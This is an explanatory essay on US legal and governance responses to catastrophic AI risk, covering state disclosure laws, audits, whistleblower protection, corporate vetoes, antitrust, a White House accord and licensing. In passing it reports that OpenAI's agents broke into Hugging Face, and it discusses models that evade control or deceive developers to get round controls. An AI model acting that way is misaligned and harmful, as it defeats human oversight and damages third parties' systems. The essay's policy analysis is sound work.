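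In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked. The developer would then pay for the extreme risk while it still had the money. US courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Legislatures could change that, but they have less power over the Supreme Court's view that the Constitution seldom allows punitive damages of ten or more times the actual harm.

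### Three state laws on disclosure

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk. California's law, SB 53, came first, and the other two states copied most of its definitions. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

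A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

A large developer must publish a safety framework for these risks and follow it. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must send state officials a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

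The table compares the three laws. Its Illinois entries on incidents and whistleblowers are based on the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
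| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones |

New York's RAISE Act comes closest to ordinary regulation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to file a statement of ownership with the office and share its running costs. A developer that doesn't file the statement can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

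Both laws became weaker before they reached their final form. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the changes to SB 53 included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and making the assessments of internal models confidential. New York's legislature originally banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final act has no such ban. None of the three states now limits how much risk a developer may take. They require developers to publish their own limits and keep to them, but developers can change those limits if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

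The penalties are also small next to a large developer's revenue. Supporters can reply that a lawsuit by a state attorney general hurts a company more than the fine does, since it can frighten customers and produce evidence for private claims. The threat of a lawsuit may deter a company that depends on its reputation, but it does little to reduce risks that customers don't care about.

Another weakness of SB 53 is its definition of a critical safety incident, which may not cover one of the most serious AI incidents of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody died, so the break-in would probably be reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even then, the law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, and lawyers could argue over whether a test of hacking skills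 was such a test.

The federal government may also try to overturn these laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so overturning one would require a court ruling or an act of Congress.

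### Auditors and embedded evaluators

A published framework helps little if nobody can check whether the company follows it. Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an independent audit. Large developers must hire an auditor every year to check their compliance and internal controls, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to another California State Assembly analysis.

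Audits have a conflict of interest because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The engrossed Illinois bill bars either party from having a financial interest in the other and bars payment that depends on the result. The auditor must see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. These rules reduce the conflict, but the developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year. The audit tests whether a developer obeys the law and its own framework, so a developer with a vague framework could pass easily.

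California began by regulating AI auditors, through two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the laws regulate who may carry out an audit. They don't make audits compulsory, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests they do. From 2029 anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with Californian law must register with the state. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the company within the past 12 months.

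SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. The California State Senate describes the scheme as a flexible framework that takes effect on 1 January. According to Mondaq, one of the laws lets an audit reduce developers' legal liability for harm, which gives them a commercial reason to accept inspection. The reduced liability could also weaken their incentive to prevent accidents if courts gave much credit for a superficial audit.

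Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to carry out parts of SB 813 about a year sooner. His order also raises the possibility of placing approved verifiers inside frontier companies and of a government-verified "kill switch". Anthropic already voluntarily works with embedded evaluators. An embedded evaluator can notice that staff have skipped a test, while a yearly auditor mostly sees documents that staff wrote afterwards.

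Evaluators who spend months with a company may come to share its outlook, and a company that invited them can ask them to leave. A law could give evaluators a right of access and let them report to a regulator. It would also have to protect the company's secrets, since an evaluator with an employee's access could reveal them to a competitor.

### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about a danger before auditors do. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing shares they had earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. California's SB 53 bans contracts that stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true.

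A large developer must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, update them every month and share the reports with its directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway, which is a much higher standard of proof than in ordinary civil cases.

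Companies worry that whistleblower laws encourage leaks. SB 53 largely avoids this because it protects reports to officials and managers but adds no protection for going to the press. Its larger problem is that it covers few people, only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who notices something alarming while making a model faster may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, although outside contractors do much of the industry's testing.

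### Who can stop a release

Disclosure laws leave decisions with a company's usual managers. Some reformers want to give a veto to people who don't profit from a release. Becoming a public benefit corporation doesn't create that veto, because investors still elect the directors, so OpenAI and Anthropic have each added another body.

Since a restructuring in October 2025, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company and can remove them. OpenAI also made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had to decide whether to oppose the restructuring. Under these commitments, a safety committee of the foundation can halt a release, and the company's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests on questions of safety and security. The rule for directors is much stricter than the law on public benefit corporations,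 which requires directors to weigh those interests.

The OpenAI Foundation isn't fully independent, however. Nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring. Its wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares, so a delay that lowered their price would leave it less to spend on charity. A legal power can also be hard to use. The non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days.

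The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the company's directors. The trust cannot block a release directly, so it would have to elect directors willing to block it. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent.

This kind of control can continue after a company lists on the stock market. Meta's founder kept special voting shares after the company listed, and a trust or foundation can keep them too. But a listing brings in shareholders who mostly want a return. Employees paid in shares can also see every day how investors react to the company's decisions.

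A safety promise in a listed company's official filings is more credible than one in a blog post, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But investors can sue only over their own losses.

A trust or foundation restrains just one company, so supporters of these structures still need an answer to the race.

### Slowing down together

In Gan's model, a rule covering every developer would reduce the danger far more than one developer's restraint. The most direct remedy would be for companies to agree to slow down, but competition law is an obstacle. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who agree to delay their products look much like a cartel.

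Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had forbidden engineers to compete on price. The society argued that competition would produce cheap and dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept an argument that competition itself was unreasonable. AI developers who agreed on a release date would have to show how their case differed from that one.

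Companies can still share information about dangerous behaviour in models, write technical standards and jointly ask Congress for a law. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement approved by the government. Officials used this procedure during the Covid-19 pandemic. Using it for AI would require the president to find that the agreement serves national defence, which is unlikely while Trump believes slowing down would help China.

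The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for safety controls at AI companies but doesn't slow them down. Trump and six technology executives, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of the board in charge of getting problems fixed.

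The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose an examiner and a test that suit it, and a company that cuts corners faces no penalty under the accord itself. The accord's best feature is that rivals have accepted the same list of controls, which gives lawmakers a text to work from. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

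Licensing would require by law precautions that companies can't safely agree on among themselves. A developer would need a permit before training or releasing a powerful model, as a drug company needs approval for a medicine. If every company has to pass the same tests, none will fall behind its competitors by taking the time to do so. New York's filing requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, and the developer doesn't have to show that its model is safe.

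Opponents argue that a licensing office would be slow, would know less than the companies and might refuse harmless products to protect itself from blame. Supporters can limit the licence to the few most capable models and set deadlines for decisions. The shortage of expertise would remain a serious problem, because nobody yet has a reliable test for some of the dangers, as Anthropic discovered with biological weapons. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the office should approve any model it couldn't prove dangerous, which would change little, or refuse any model it couldn't prove safe, which might block every advanced model.

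### Large firms, relocation and industry influence

Opponents of nearly all these measures argue that rules favour large firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more sales. The state laws avoid most of this problem by placing their main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. Compulsory insurance and licensing are harder to limit to large companies, because a small company can train a dangerous model too. A start-up that had to show it could pay $60 billion would probably never open. Having fewer competitors might make a race safer, as it does in several of the models, but customers would pay more and a few companies would gain more political power.

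A developer that moved its offices from San Francisco to Singapore would keep the same legal duties unless it also gave up its customers, which weakens the objection about relocation. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. The EU's rules likewise apply to foreign companies that sell there. Relocation would matter more if a law restricted training itself, because a company could train a model abroad and use it only for its own research. National limits on training would therefore need some agreement between countries.

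Software companies have a more practical complaint about dealing with several sets of rules. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's audit laws because they could make regulation more fragmented. OpenAI supported the laws. Legislators can reduce the burden by accepting one another's rules. California and New York allow officials to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports, and another bill before the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444, would treat some developers as complying with part of the bill if they agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements. A federal law could simplify compliance by replacing the state laws altogether, but a weaker one would leave the public less protected.

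Critics also suspect that the regulated companies write the rules. Anthropic supported SB 53, which requires large developers to publish frameworks that the leading ones already had. Under the White House accord, the signatories develop standards themselves in regular meetings. Some company involvement is hard to avoid, because company staff know how the models work. That involvement is less worrying when a legislature sets the duty and an outsider checks compliance, as in Illinois, than when companies write the standard, choose the auditor and face no penalty.

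### Models sold only to armed forces

SB 53 has no general military exemption. Supplying a model to an army counts as deploying it, because the developer is making it available to a third party. A large developer that trained a model above the threshold solely for the Pentagon would still have to assess whether the model could escape control, and to report a critical incident.

But all three state laws exclude risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government", so the developer could ignore deaths in lawful strikes. It could also black out parts of the documents it publishes to protect national security. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so the Pentagon could override the duty to publish by putting a secrecy clause in the contract. The laws wouldn't cover most targeting software anyway, because it needs far less computing power than the threshold.

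Whistleblowers face similar limits. An employee with security clearance who gave classified details to California's attorney general could be committing a federal crime, even if state law allowed the disclosure. The employee would have to report through the federal government's channels.

Liability would have little effect on military models. US law bars claims against the government over combat, and a 1988 Supreme Court ruling protects contractors that build equipment to precise government specifications and warn of the dangers they know about. If victims can rarely win, an insurer has few claims to pay and little reason to demand precautions. In the EU, it is unclear whether the duties that the Commission enforces with fines apply to a model trained only for an army.

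A veto inside a company covers military and civilian models alike. OpenAI's safety committee could halt a model meant for the Pentagon, although under the D.C. Circuit's ruling in the Anthropic case, the government might punish the company for doing so. The White House accord also covers frontier models in general, but nobody can enforce it. A training licence would reach military models most directly, because the developer would need it before the model had any customer. Lawmakers could still exempt developers working for the armed forces, and defence departments would probably ask them to.
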